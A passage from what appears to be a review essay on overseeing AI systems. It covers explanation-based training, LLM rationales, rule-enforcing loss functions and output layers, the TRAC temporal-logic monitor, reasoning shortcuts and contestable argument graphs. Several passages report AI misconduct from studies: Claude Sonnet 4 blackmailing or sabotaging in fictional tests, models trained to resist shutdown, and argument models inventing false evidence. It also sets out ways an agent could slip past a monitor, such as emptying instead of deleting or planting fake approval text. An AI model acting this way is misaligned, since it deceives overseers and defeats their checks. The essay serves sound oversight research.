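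L is 1 if the answer is unchanged at step i of removing the least important pixels, and 0 otherwise. M is defined the same way for the most important pixels, and n is the number of steps. The score is high if removing the "important" pixels quickly changes the answer and removing the "unimportant" ones does not.

The main results for the convolutional network were:

| Addition to training | Accuracy with a random shortcut | Importance mass |
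|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Average gains of up to 4.8 points | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | Rarely improved | No consistent gain |
| Invariance and Alignment | Average gains of at most 1.6 points | Average gains of up to 14 points |

So the methods that improved the maps most did little to improve the decisions. The maps also improved mainly when the explanation method was based on gradients, like the one used in training. Explanation methods that cover parts of the image showed weaker and less consistent gains, as one would expect if training had changed the gradients more than the decisions.

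Sufficiency helped most with coloured squares and with backgrounds that matched the item 95% of the time. In these cases, foreground preference usually rose too. Sufficiency helped less with tints, because the item keeps its tint when it is cut out. The benefits of the four additions did not add up when all four were used together.

The deletion test did not show which networks had improved. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, Sufficiency raised accuracy and foreground preference, but the deletion score fell for all six explanation methods. With squares that matched 95% of the time, the combined training improved accuracy, foreground preference and importance mass, but the deletion score fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had moved further towards the item than the network's decisions had. Before the extra training, a map that highlighted the square could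 score well because the network did use the square. A high deletion score therefore means that a map reflects the evidence the network uses, whether or not it is the right evidence.

The case against penalties on explanations is weaker than these results suggest. Ghitu and colleagues got large improvements in behaviour from penalties on gradients. One possible reason for the difference is that Invariance penalises the *share* of the map outside the item, so a network can reduce the penalty by becoming more sensitive to the item without becoming less sensitive to the shortcut. If both have a total gradient of 1, half the map lies outside the item. Raising the item's total to 9 cuts that share to 10%, although the shortcut affects the output as much as before. The penalty of Ross and colleagues depends on the size of the gradient, so it would not reward this change.

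The penalties may also have been too weak. Ross and colleagues advise making the penalty about as large as the prediction error, within a factor of ten. Dembinsky and colleagues multiplied their penalty by at most 1, although the unmultiplied penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the error. They reply that even small multipliers changed the maps and that larger ones added little, but this is evidence only about the maps.

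The gains of 1.6 points may also be slightly too high because, according to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each addition by accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, then reported the gain on the same images. An overseer may have no such images for making this choice. If every available X-ray from one hospital carries that hospital's tag, someone has to remove or swap some tags before anyone can tell whether training has worked.

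### Reasons for language models

Language models can learn from reasons written in ordinary sentences, called rationales, but these do not always help. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on 18 tasks with and without rationales written by another language model. Rationales improved accuracy by more than 40% on all four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that training with rationales helped on new language tasks, especially for smaller models. The models in that study answered these tasks directly, whereas those of Zhu and colleagues wrote a rationale first.

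A model can also become dependent on the rationales. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) compared a model that always saw worked reasoning during training with one that received hints only after failing. When tested on mathematics, the first model did slightly better with correct hints but worse with wrong hints or none.

The experiments most relevant to oversight measure harmful actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did one of these things in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

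A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to users facing a dilemma, worked equally well and did better in a broader audit. Training on situations that closely resembled the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in audits of other situations, so the test became less useful for finding problems. An explanation penalty that improves only the maps fails in much the same way.

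Whether the reasons themselves did the work is less certain, because the better examples may have differed in other ways. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a more controlled test with a harmless habit. They trained a small model on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, then counted boxes in its answers to other questions:

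| Training examples | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With a neutral sentence that does not mention boxes | 62.5% |
| With the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

The meaning of the sentence mattered, but an irrelevant sentence still produced more than half of the improvement. De la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates of 21.5% or higher. Studies of rationales should therefore include a control with irrelevant text of similar length. The comparison between 15% and 3% lacks one. The sentence about boxes is also closer to a general rule than to a reason, since it does not say what the boxes are for.

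Training a model on reasons can also strengthen bad behaviour. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained versions of a model to argue against being shut down. The version whose training answers gave the most explicit reasons for keeping it running resisted most strongly in new situations.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing which reason a model has learned. They first trained one copy of a language model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions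 on political questions. As in the linear model with two equal features, the conversations fitted both reasons equally well, so the documents determined how each copy generalised.

Li and colleagues used the same method to reduce harmful actions like those in the Claude experiments, and the rate fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. They also compared three documents built on the same five rules: one with only the rules, one that also explained the values behind them, and one that added many detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with the explanations and to 12% with the subrules.

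The effects of such training may not last. De la Fuente and Conmy used the fine-tuning examples of Li and colleagues and found that further training on harmless material could erase the good behaviour without reducing the model's general ability. The behaviour survived better if the model had first been trained on the explanatory documents, or if its training had included some of its own ordinary answers. An overseer who relies on taught reasons would have to repeat the behavioural tests after each later round of training, because ordinary capability tests would not reveal the loss.

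## Can logical rules keep a neural network within limits?

Training on reasons can make harmful actions rarer, but it cannot rule them out. A logical rule can act on a network in three places. A rule in the training loss penalizes violations, so the network only learns a tendency to obey it. A rule in the output layer guarantees compliance by removing forbidden answers. A monitor uses the rule to check a system's actions while the system runs.

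### A penalty for breaking the rule

Suppose the network that screens deletion requests has three outputs, "allow", "refuse" and "ask a person". It switches them on with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule is that exactly one must be on. The semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced, is

semantic loss = −ln( probability that the outputs satisfy the rule )

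To calculate it, treat the outputs as independent and add up the combinations that the rule permits:

| Outputs | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only "allow" is on | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.336 |
| Only "refuse" is on | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.096 |
| Only "ask a person" is on | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.056 |
| The rule holds | sum | 0.488 |

The loss is −ln 0.488 = 0.717, and it would be zero if the rule were certain to hold. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus a weight w times this loss. The semantic loss is lower for a definite answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the example, it pushes "allow" up and the other two down because "allow" is already ahead.

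The semantic loss needs no labels, so developers can also apply it to requests that nobody has judged. It raised a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 78.5% to 98.4% when only 100 digits were labelled and many more were unlabelled. It made almost no difference when every image had a label.

Xu and colleagues also tried two much harder rules. One required the network's outputs to form a path between two points on a small grid, and the other required them to form a complete ranking of four types of sushi.

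| Test | Outputs that obey the rule | Outputs that are completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | 7.0% → 69.9% | 5.6% → 28.5% |
| Rankings | 2.7% → 55.3% | 1.0% → 13.6% |

These are large gains, but 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a semantic loss of zero during training would not guarantee compliance on new inputs.

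The penalty also has to compete with the labels. Suppose the training data contain wrongful approvals, so that a certain kind of request always has the label "allow" although the rule forbids it. If p is the probability the network gives to "allow", training minimises −ln p − w × ln(1 − p), which is lowest at

p = 1 / (1 + w)

With w = 1, the network ends up at 50%. A weight of 9 brings this down to 10%, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

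### Moving probability to permitted outputs

An output layer can enforce the rule whatever the labels were. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace a network's last layer with one that computes

p(output) = q(output) × c(input, output) / Z(input)

Here q is the probability before the rule applies, c is 1 if the rule permits the output for this input and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the total probability of all permitted outputs. Dividing by Z makes the results add up to 1. In the example, Z is 0.488, so "allow" gets 0.69, "refuse" 0.20 and "ask a person" 0.11.

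A second rule could be that the network must never allow the deletion of somebody else's file. For such a request, "allow" gets a probability of zero. Z falls to 0.152, so "refuse" gets 0.63 and "ask a person" gets 0.37. The layer keeps the network's relative preference between the two permitted answers. It also needs the file's ownership as an input, because the second rule depends on it.

Z is hard to compute because each additional yes-or-no output doubles the number of combinations, and 50 outputs have about 10^15. Ahmed and colleagues avoid listing every combination by compiling the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the calculation. For some rules, the circuit becomes too large.

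*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a layer that needs less computation and changes the network's probabilities just enough to make a permitted answer the most probable. Suppose a network gives "allow" 0.5, "refuse" 0.3 and "ask a person" 0.2, and the rules permit only "refuse". CASPER averages the probabilities of "allow" and "refuse", then puts "refuse" ahead by a small margin. With a margin of 0.01, "refuse" gets 0.405 and "allow" 0.395. If the network has several outputs, CASPER settles them one at a time, after computing which early choices would leave a later output with no permitted value.

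This guarantee covers only the top answer. "Allow" still has a probability of 0.395, so a system that samples its answers from the probabilities, as language models often do, could allow the deletion. Ahmed and colleagues' layer would prevent this by giving forbidden answers a probability of zero.

CASPER always produced a valid path on 30-by-30 maps from the game Warcraft. Other methods that guarantee valid paths ran out of time, and approximate methods produced valid paths in less than 7% of cases. On Sudoku, CASPER got 66% of boards completely right, compared with 25% for the strongest alternative that could handle the task. The rest of CASPER's boards obeyed the rules of Sudoku but were wrong. An overseer therefore has to measure accuracy separately from rule compliance, since a screening network that refused every request would also obey the ownership rule.

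### No deletion before approval

Many requirements concern the order of events over a long series of actions. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses them by adding operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The requirement "no deletion before approval" becomes:

(NOT deletion UNTIL approval) OR (ALWAYS NOT deletion)

The second half is necessary because UNTIL alone requires an approval to come eventually, and an agent that never deletes anything doesn't need one.

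Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, present a monitor called TRAC that checks such formulas using only a system's inputs and outputs. After each step, a component called the labeller reports which events have occurred. TRAC then rewrites the formula into whatever must still hold for the rest of the run:

| Step | What happens | What must still hold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
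| 1 | The agent lists the files | The whole rule | Undecided |
| 2 | The agent asks for approval | The whole rule | Undecided |
| 3 | The agent deletes a file | Nothing can satisfy the rule now | Violated |

If a manager had given approval at step 3, the verdict would have been "satisfied" from then on, so one approval would permit every later deletion of any file. Unlike the rules of inductive logic programming, this kind of LTL has no variables, so "approval for this file" needs a separate formula for each file.

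Alamdari and colleagues also have a version of TRAC that restarts a rule after each verdict, so that it can count repeated violations. Here that would cause a different mistake. The rule would restart once the manager approved, so the approved deletion at the next step would count as a violation unless the labeller kept reporting that the approval was still in force. An overseer should try a formula on a few good and bad traces before relying on it.

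Some requirements can never be shown to be violated, however long the log is. If the rule is that every invoice must eventually be paid, an unpaid invoice could still be paid later, so the verdict stays undecided. Adding a deadline solves this, because an invoice still unpaid after the deadline violates the rule.

### What the monitor can and cannot guarantee

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labeller is perfect. If TRAC reports a violation, nothing that happens later could satisfy the rule, and if it reports that the rule is satisfied, nothing later could break it. The proof doesn't cover whether the labeller recognises a deletion or an approval. An agent might empty a file instead of deleting it, or run a script that deletes it. A document might contain the sentence "the manager has approved this", which the labeller could mistake for an approval. If the labeller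 misjudges any of these, TRAC's report can be wrong even though its logic is correct.

To find out how much this matters, Alamdari and colleagues had language model agents deliver packages by truck, prepare a meal or take measurements with a thermometer in three simulated environments, under rules such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1". They then compared two ways of finding violations in the logs. In one, a language model read the log and the rules and judged every step. In the other, a language model only labelled the events, and TRAC used the labels to check for violations. They scored each method by its F1, averaged over 40 runs. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if there are few false alarms and few misses.

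TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest. Even with a small labeller, Qwen 2.5 7B, it did at least as well as much larger models judging alone. Giving the judges a correct list of the events at each step did not reliably help them, which suggests that their main difficulty was reasoning about order and timing. In a separate test on artificial logs, the smaller models began to fail when about 10 steps separated two related events. The larger ones handled simple rules over gaps of up to 1,000 steps but did worse on complicated rules.

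The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, running with perfect labels. A badly translated formula therefore could not count against it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may judge long logs much better. TRAC's calculation would still have the advantage of being exact and easy to inspect.

Labelling accuracy was 98% to 99% in the thermometer task and 87% to 99% in the cooking task, but only 77% to 79% in the truck task, where larger models did no better than small ones. Alamdari and colleagues call language models highly effective labellers, which overstates their accuracy in the truck task. Checking each of 10 steps for deletion and approval takes 20 labels. If errors were independent, a labeller with 99% accuracy would get all 20 right 82% of the time, and one with 78% accuracy less than 1% of the time. Not every wrong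 label changes the verdict, but an overseer should take labels from system records wherever possible, because a file system's log is better evidence of a deletion than a language model's reading of what the agent wrote.

A monitor that only reports a deletion after it has happened can't prevent it. To enforce a limit, the monitor has to check each proposed action and block those that would break a rule. Alamdari and colleagues tested a less strict approach, an extended monitor that samples possible continuations, estimates the risk of a violation within the next three steps, and intervenes if the risk is too high. It can choose the best of five alternative actions, remind the agent of the rule, or hand over to a copy of the model instructed only to comply.

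These three interventions lowered violation rates with little loss of performance, but did not eliminate violations. For every model in every environment, at least one of the three helped. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, even if none had any effect, the best of the three would beat the original agent about three times in four by chance.

### Stopping for the wrong reason

Some networks learn the terms of a rule instead of receiving them from a labeller. One part of the system recognises concepts in an image, and a logical layer derives the decision from them. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car follows this rule:

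stop IF pedestrian OR red light

The training labels record only whether the car should stop, not whether there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa can therefore have perfect accuracy and never break the rule that the car must stop for either. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the model satisfies the rules and the labels even though its internal concepts have the wrong meanings.

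The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network with a new rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency. It would classify a pedestrian as a red light and drive on. The car's explanations would also be wrong, because it would report a red light where there is only a person. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true would be misleading too, since "pedestrian" would not mean what the reader thinks.

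Shortcuts can arise when the same decision follows from more than one combination of concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong one. More data of the same kind does not help, even an infinite amount without errors. Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of shortcuts, not counting those that mix several meanings at random:

shortcuts = (ways to reassign the concepts that still give every training label) − 1

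In the driving example, the two concepts, pedestrian and red light, can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. Only "no pedestrian and no red light" lets the car go, so it has to keep its meaning. The network can map each of the other three, which all mean "stop", to any of those three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings. One of these is the intended meaning, and subtracting it leaves 26 shortcuts.

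The formula shows what can reduce the number:

- A stricter rule helps if it separates the concepts. If the label were 2 × (pedestrian) + (red light), each combination would have its own label and there would be no shortcuts.
- More varied training data can rule out wrong readings. If a network only sees that a 4 and a 5 add up to 9 and that a 3 and a 2 add up to 5, it can read them as 3 and 6, and as 1 and 4. Examples with other pairs of digits can exclude this.
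- A different training objective can add a cost for wrong readings, for instance by using some concept labels.
- A less flexible network can learn fewer of them. If it recognises each concept from a separate part of the input, it cannot easily swap them.

A program called countrss estimates this number before training. After training, an overseer can compare the network's concepts with a labelled sample. Without labels, the overseer can train several networks and look for inputs on which their concepts disagree, although agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are right.

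### Anchoring the concepts

Labelling every concept in every image would take a lot of work. *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a few labelled examples as anchors. For each concept, the network averages its internal representations of the examples to form a prototype, and it classifies a new input by its distance from the prototypes. Training on the rule can then no longer freely change a concept's meaning.

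They compared this with other remedies on a task in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits from only the sums of pairs. The table gives the F1 scores for recognising the digits with DeepProbLog, which derives its answers through a logical layer, and with a system that uses the semantic loss.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Make the network rebuild the image from its concepts | 0.07 | 0.01 |
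| Encourage it to use all the concepts | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Label every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| These three together | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Prototypes, with one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 |

One label per digit was therefore enough when the network used it as an anchor. The next comparison shows how far this carries over to other tasks. All the scores are for DeepProbLog, and the middle column shows what happens if the network simply trains on the labelled images first:

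| Task | No remedy | Training on the labels first | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Photographs from a car | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the shapes, most of the improvement came from having labels at all. On real driving scenes, 126 labelled photographs raised the score only to 0.16, and results varied so much between runs that even this gain is uncertain. According to Marconato and colleagues, none of the four kinds of remedy tried on the driving task removes all the shortcuts.

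Prototypes also depend on someone knowing which concepts to label. On the shapes, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no examples, and to 0.42 when two had none.

The same problem could affect the screening network. It might be required to refuse a deletion whenever the file belongs to somebody else or a court has ordered the company to keep it. The network may confuse these two reasons and still make every decision correctly, because either one requires a refusal. If the company later lets managers delete their staff's files, the network might start allowing the deletion of evidence. Taking both facts from the company's records would avoid the shortcut.

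### Where the rules come from, and what an error does

People wrote most of the rules in these experiments. For the truck deliveries, a program translated existing specifications into LTL. Alamdari and colleagues translated the rules for the other two environments by hand. A language model could also translate the rules, but somebody would have to check that each formula matches the original sentence.

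A learner, such as an inductive logic programming system, can also supply the rules, provided that it learns from correct decisions and not from the network's own. Even then, high accuracy is not enough, because an output layer could perfectly enforce the argument-based rules for the imaginary welfare benefit and still award it to applicants with too few years of contributions.

Suppose the ownership rule forgets that administrators may delete other people's files. The effect depends on where the rule acts:

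| Place | What the faulty rule does | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Makes the network less willing to allow administrators' requests, even if their labels are correct | Retrain the network |
| Output layer | Blocks every such request, however confident the network is | Change the rule, and possibly retrain |
| Monitor | Raises a false alarm, or blocks the action if it has that power | Change the rule |

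The error in the loss is the hardest to find. With w = 1, the formula p = 1 / (1 + w) again gives 50%, this time for requests that the network should allow, and nobody could trace that 50% to a line in the rule. In an output layer, the same error soon produces complaints from administrators. A rule that is too weak produces no complaints in any of the three places, because nothing happens when it should have applied. Contradictory rules are especially dangerous in an output layer because they can leave no permitted answer. Z is then zero and the formula has no result.

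A monitor is the safest place to try a new rule. An overseer can run the rule on old logs without affecting anyone, read the cases it would have blocked, and correct it before giving it control over the network's outputs. To find out whether the rule is too weak, the overseer also needs logs of known violations, including some that an attacker has tried to disguise.

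## Do argument graphs make a language model's decisions open to challenge?

A monitor can enforce "no deletion before approval" because the rule's terms are definite. Many questions, such as whether anybody still needs a file or which treatment suits a patient, instead require weighing reasons. For these, an argumentative language model writes reasons for and against an answer, and a fixed formula computes the verdict. In argument-based rule learning an expert supplies the reasons, but here the language model does, and people can dispute them afterwards.

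### From arguments to a verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced the method for deciding whether a claim is true. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments.
2. The model gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is by itself.
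3. A formula called DF-QuAD combines the scores. The claim counts as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of the supporters (s1, s2 and so on) into a total S, and those of the attackers into a total A:

S = 1 − (1 − s1) × (1 − s2) × …

A = 1 − (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) × …

A side with no arguments has a total of 0. If the claim's own base score is b, its final strength is

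b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if S is at least as large as A

b − b × (A − S) if A is larger

For example, the claim "nobody needs this file any more" might have a base score of 0.5. The supporting argument, "a newer version exists", has a score of 0.8, and the attacking argument, "somebody opened the file last week", has a score of 0.6. The claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the verdict is true. If a user who knows that the newer version is incomplete lowers the supporting argument's score to 0.3, the claim's final score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.35, and the verdict changes to false.

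The user could instead add the objection as a new argument against the supporter. An objection with a score of 0.5 would reduce the supporter's score from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The claim would then end with a score of 0.4, which also counts as false.

Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes never move the claim's strength in the wrong direction. For example, raising a supporter's score cannot weaken the claim. But a change may have no effect. If one supporter has a strength of 1, S is 1 whatever the strengths of the others, so correcting a second supporter does nothing. Another formula, the quadratic energy model, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee that rules this out.

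DF-QuAD also counts repetition as extra evidence. If the model adds a second attacker, "people have used the file recently", with the same 0.6 score as the original, A rises to 0.84. The claim falls to 0.48 and the verdict flips, although the second attacker adds no new information. The original system avoided this by allowing only one argument on each side, but later systems allow several.

### What the graph explains

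The explanation is faithful in the sense that the verdict depends only on the arguments and scores in the graph, so anyone can recompute it. When a model states its own rules, however, its answers may not follow from them.

The graph doesn't show where the arguments and scores came from. The model might rate "a newer version exists" at 0.8 partly because a manager made the request, and the graph would show only the 0.8. An overseer could test for this by changing the requester from a manager to a trainee and comparing the two graphs.

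The graph also does not explain the answer the model would have given without it. In Zhou's terms, the graph is a replacement for that answer. Freedman and colleagues give the example "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". The language model Mixtral labelled this claim false when asked directly, and again after writing out its reasoning, but the claim came out as true in the graph built from its arguments.

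### The price in accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models from 2023 and 2024 on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table averages the accuracy of the seven models, using graphs with one argument on each side:

| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Written reasoning, then an answer | 74% | 68% | 62% |
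| Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Graph, claim starts at the model's own confidence | 74% | 66% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the graphs perform about as well as the usual methods, but that holds only for the last row, where the calculation includes the model's own confidence in the claim, which no argument explains. If that confidence is 0.9, the attackers' total must exceed the supporters' by at least 0.44 for the claim to be judged false. In the Kepler example, the supporter scored 0.85, the attacker 0.70 and the claim ended at 0.75, so it must have started at about 0.71. If it had started at 0.5, the same arguments would have raised it only to 0.575.

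When the decision depended only on the arguments, accuracy was five to seven percentage points lower than with a direct question. GPT-4o, a stronger model tested only on the medical claims, dropped further, from 85% when asked directly to 74% with a neutral graph.

Training can recover the loss. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, keep the claim at 0.5 and add a third verdict, "uncertain", for strengths between one third and two thirds. They train a scoring model by running its scores through DF-QuAD and adjusting it to bring the claim's strength closer to the correct verdict. All the results below use the language model Qwen3-8B:

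| Method | Accuracy on 750 balanced claims | Average accuracy per verdict on 1,746 real-world claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct question, best trained version | 65.9% | 48.5% |
| Graph, untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Graph, trained scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |

The win on the balanced claims should be read with some caution. All the "uncertain" claims among them came from a collection of debate topics, while the others came from a different source. A trained system might therefore partly learn to recognise the type of claim.

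The training that improved the verdicts also made the scores less sensible. The correlation between the scores and the intended order of argument quality fell from 0.88 before training to 0.71 afterwards. Extra training on ranking and consistency raised it to 0.92, but accuracy on the balanced claims fell to 58.4%, no better than without training. Accuracy on the real-world claims hardly changed. Less sensible scores are a problem for oversight because a user can only dispute a score if it means roughly what it appears to mean.

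### One correction for many cases

A correction to one of these graphs affects one decision, and the model may repeat the mistake the next day. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, designed a system called ArgEval to make corrections last. It uses a language model to build a general graph for each option from policy documents, then reuses the graphs for every case. Each argument has a condition. For example, one argument against surgery for a brain tumour applies

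IF the tumour involves a critical area of the brain OR the patient's score for everyday functioning is below 50

For a new patient, the language model only extracts the relevant facts from the case description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They built graphs for nine treatments from four clinical guidelines, and created 360 fictional patients by combining different ages, sexes, tumour locations, functioning scores and results of a tumour test. An algorithm whose rules an oncologist had reviewed labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient. The table gives the share of scores that matched these labels for two language models:

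| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores each treatment directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New graphs for every patient, best of four versions | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval, best of eight versions | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, worst of eight versions | 44.3% | 62.8% |

ArgEval can therefore match direct scoring, but only two of its 16 versions beat it. The measure is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended", so a system that always answered 0.5 would match every label. This may have helped the versions of ArgEval that start each treatment at 0.5, because a treatment with no applicable arguments stays there. A separate measure of how well the scores rank the treatments doesn't have this flaw. On that measure, where 1 is perfect, the best ArgEval version in the table scored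 0.977 with Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.953 for direct scoring.

Building the graphs once also saves computation. Even the version of ArgEval that used the most computation generated less than half as much text as direct scoring.

To test corrections, Dejl and colleagues chose a version with moderate performance and looked at one elderly patient, for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments above a suitable one. They made two changes:

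- For high-dose radiotherapy, they slightly lowered the scores of the supporting arguments and raised those of the attackers.
- For surgery, they clarified the descriptions of two facts, because the language model had not recognised that surgery is unsuitable for a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain.

Across all 360 patients, the share of matching labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%. This is the best evidence that correcting one case can improve many others, but the test made such improvement easy. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so the second change could affect 120 of them, and real patients differ from one another in many more ways. The researchers also had the correct labels when they chose the changes, and they did not measure the result on a separate set of patients.

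A mistaken correction would spread just as far. Before accepting any correction, an overseer should run past cases through the old and new graphs and read those where the recommendation changes. Rerunning the cases takes little computation because the program can reuse the facts the language model has already extracted, unless the correction changes how the model extracts them.

### Rules with exceptions

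DF-QuAD gives every argument a number. Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) instead accepts or rejects arguments outright, using rules that apply unless an exception can be shown. ABA learning derives these rules from examples and background knowledge, much as inductive logic programming does.

De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2023), in *ABA Learning via ASP*, illustrate it with a courtroom. The background knowledge says that a defendant is innocent on the assumption that they are not guilty. It also says that Alex testified against Mary, that Carol testified against David and John, and that Alex is a liar. According to the examples, Mary is innocent, but David and John are not. The program then proceeds roughly as follows:

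1. It adds the facts that David and John are guilty. These fit the examples but don't help with new defendants.
2. It generalises them to a rule that anyone is guilty if a witness testified against them. This wrongly makes Mary guilty.
3. It adds an assumption to the rule, which amounts to "the testimony counts".
4. It learns when the assumption fails, which is when the witness is a liar.

The learned rules are:

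guilty(X) IF testified_against(Y, X) AND testimony_counts(Y, X)

NOT testimony_counts(Y, X) IF liar(Y)

The argument that Mary is guilty now loses to the argument that Alex is a liar. If Carol also turned out to be a liar, adding that one fact would clear David and John.

People can also challenge the rules themselves. *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025) gives the example of a system that advises a bank to refuse a loan because the applicant has had career breaks. The applicant objects that the breaks were for parental leave. The paper's method responds to such objections by allowing exceptions to some of the rules while keeping as much of the existing framework as possible. In experiments on tabular data, this needed less computation than learning the whole framework again.

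ABA learning is still small in scale. *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2024) tests it on ten problems, seven of which have nine examples or fewer. The two largest have about 700 examples each and around 6,000 background rules, and ABA learning solved them in 23 and 16 seconds. ILASP, the system that Fossemò and colleagues used to explain food preferences, failed to solve either within 15 minutes. The comparison covers running time but not accuracy on new cases.

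The 2024 method also has a weakness when used for oversight, because it requires only one acceptable set of arguments to fit all the examples. The arguments in an acceptable set don't attack each other, and together they attack every argument outside it. There can be several such sets when arguments attack each other. In the 2024 method's example about which people are pacifists, other acceptable sets give the wrong answer for some of the same people. An overseer should require a conclusion to hold in every acceptable set, as the 2023 method does.

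Like other rule learners, ABA learning needs predicates, and researchers have begun to get them from neural networks. The system of Jacob, Kori and colleagues (2025) learns ABA rules about objects that a network finds in images. In another system by De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025), a network extracts facts from descriptions of legal cases. A person can challenge the rules in both systems, but correct rules can still produce a wrong decision if the network's facts are wrong.

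### False arguments and doubtful scores

The case for using these systems in oversight is that a person can dispute a specific step and the formula then recalculates the result. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who sees a recommendation for a drug and adds that the patient has a condition that makes it unsafe. The new argument attacks the case for the drug and may reverse the recommendation. If the doctor typed the same objection into an ordinary chatbot, nothing would guarantee that the answer took it into account.

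However, the formula does not check whether an argument is true. A model can invent a newer version of a file and give that invention a score of 0.9. Training may not discourage this. In one experiment, Freedman and colleagues rewarded the argument-writing model based on how close the graph came to the correct verdict, so a false argument for the right side could receive as much reward as a true one.

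One reply is to tie arguments to evidence. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that lets users upload documents for the model to draw on. Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking each argument to the passage it came from. The reader would still have to check that the passage supports the argument. When an argument states a fact that a company's records can confirm, such as whether a newer version exists, a program could check the records and delete the argument if it is false.

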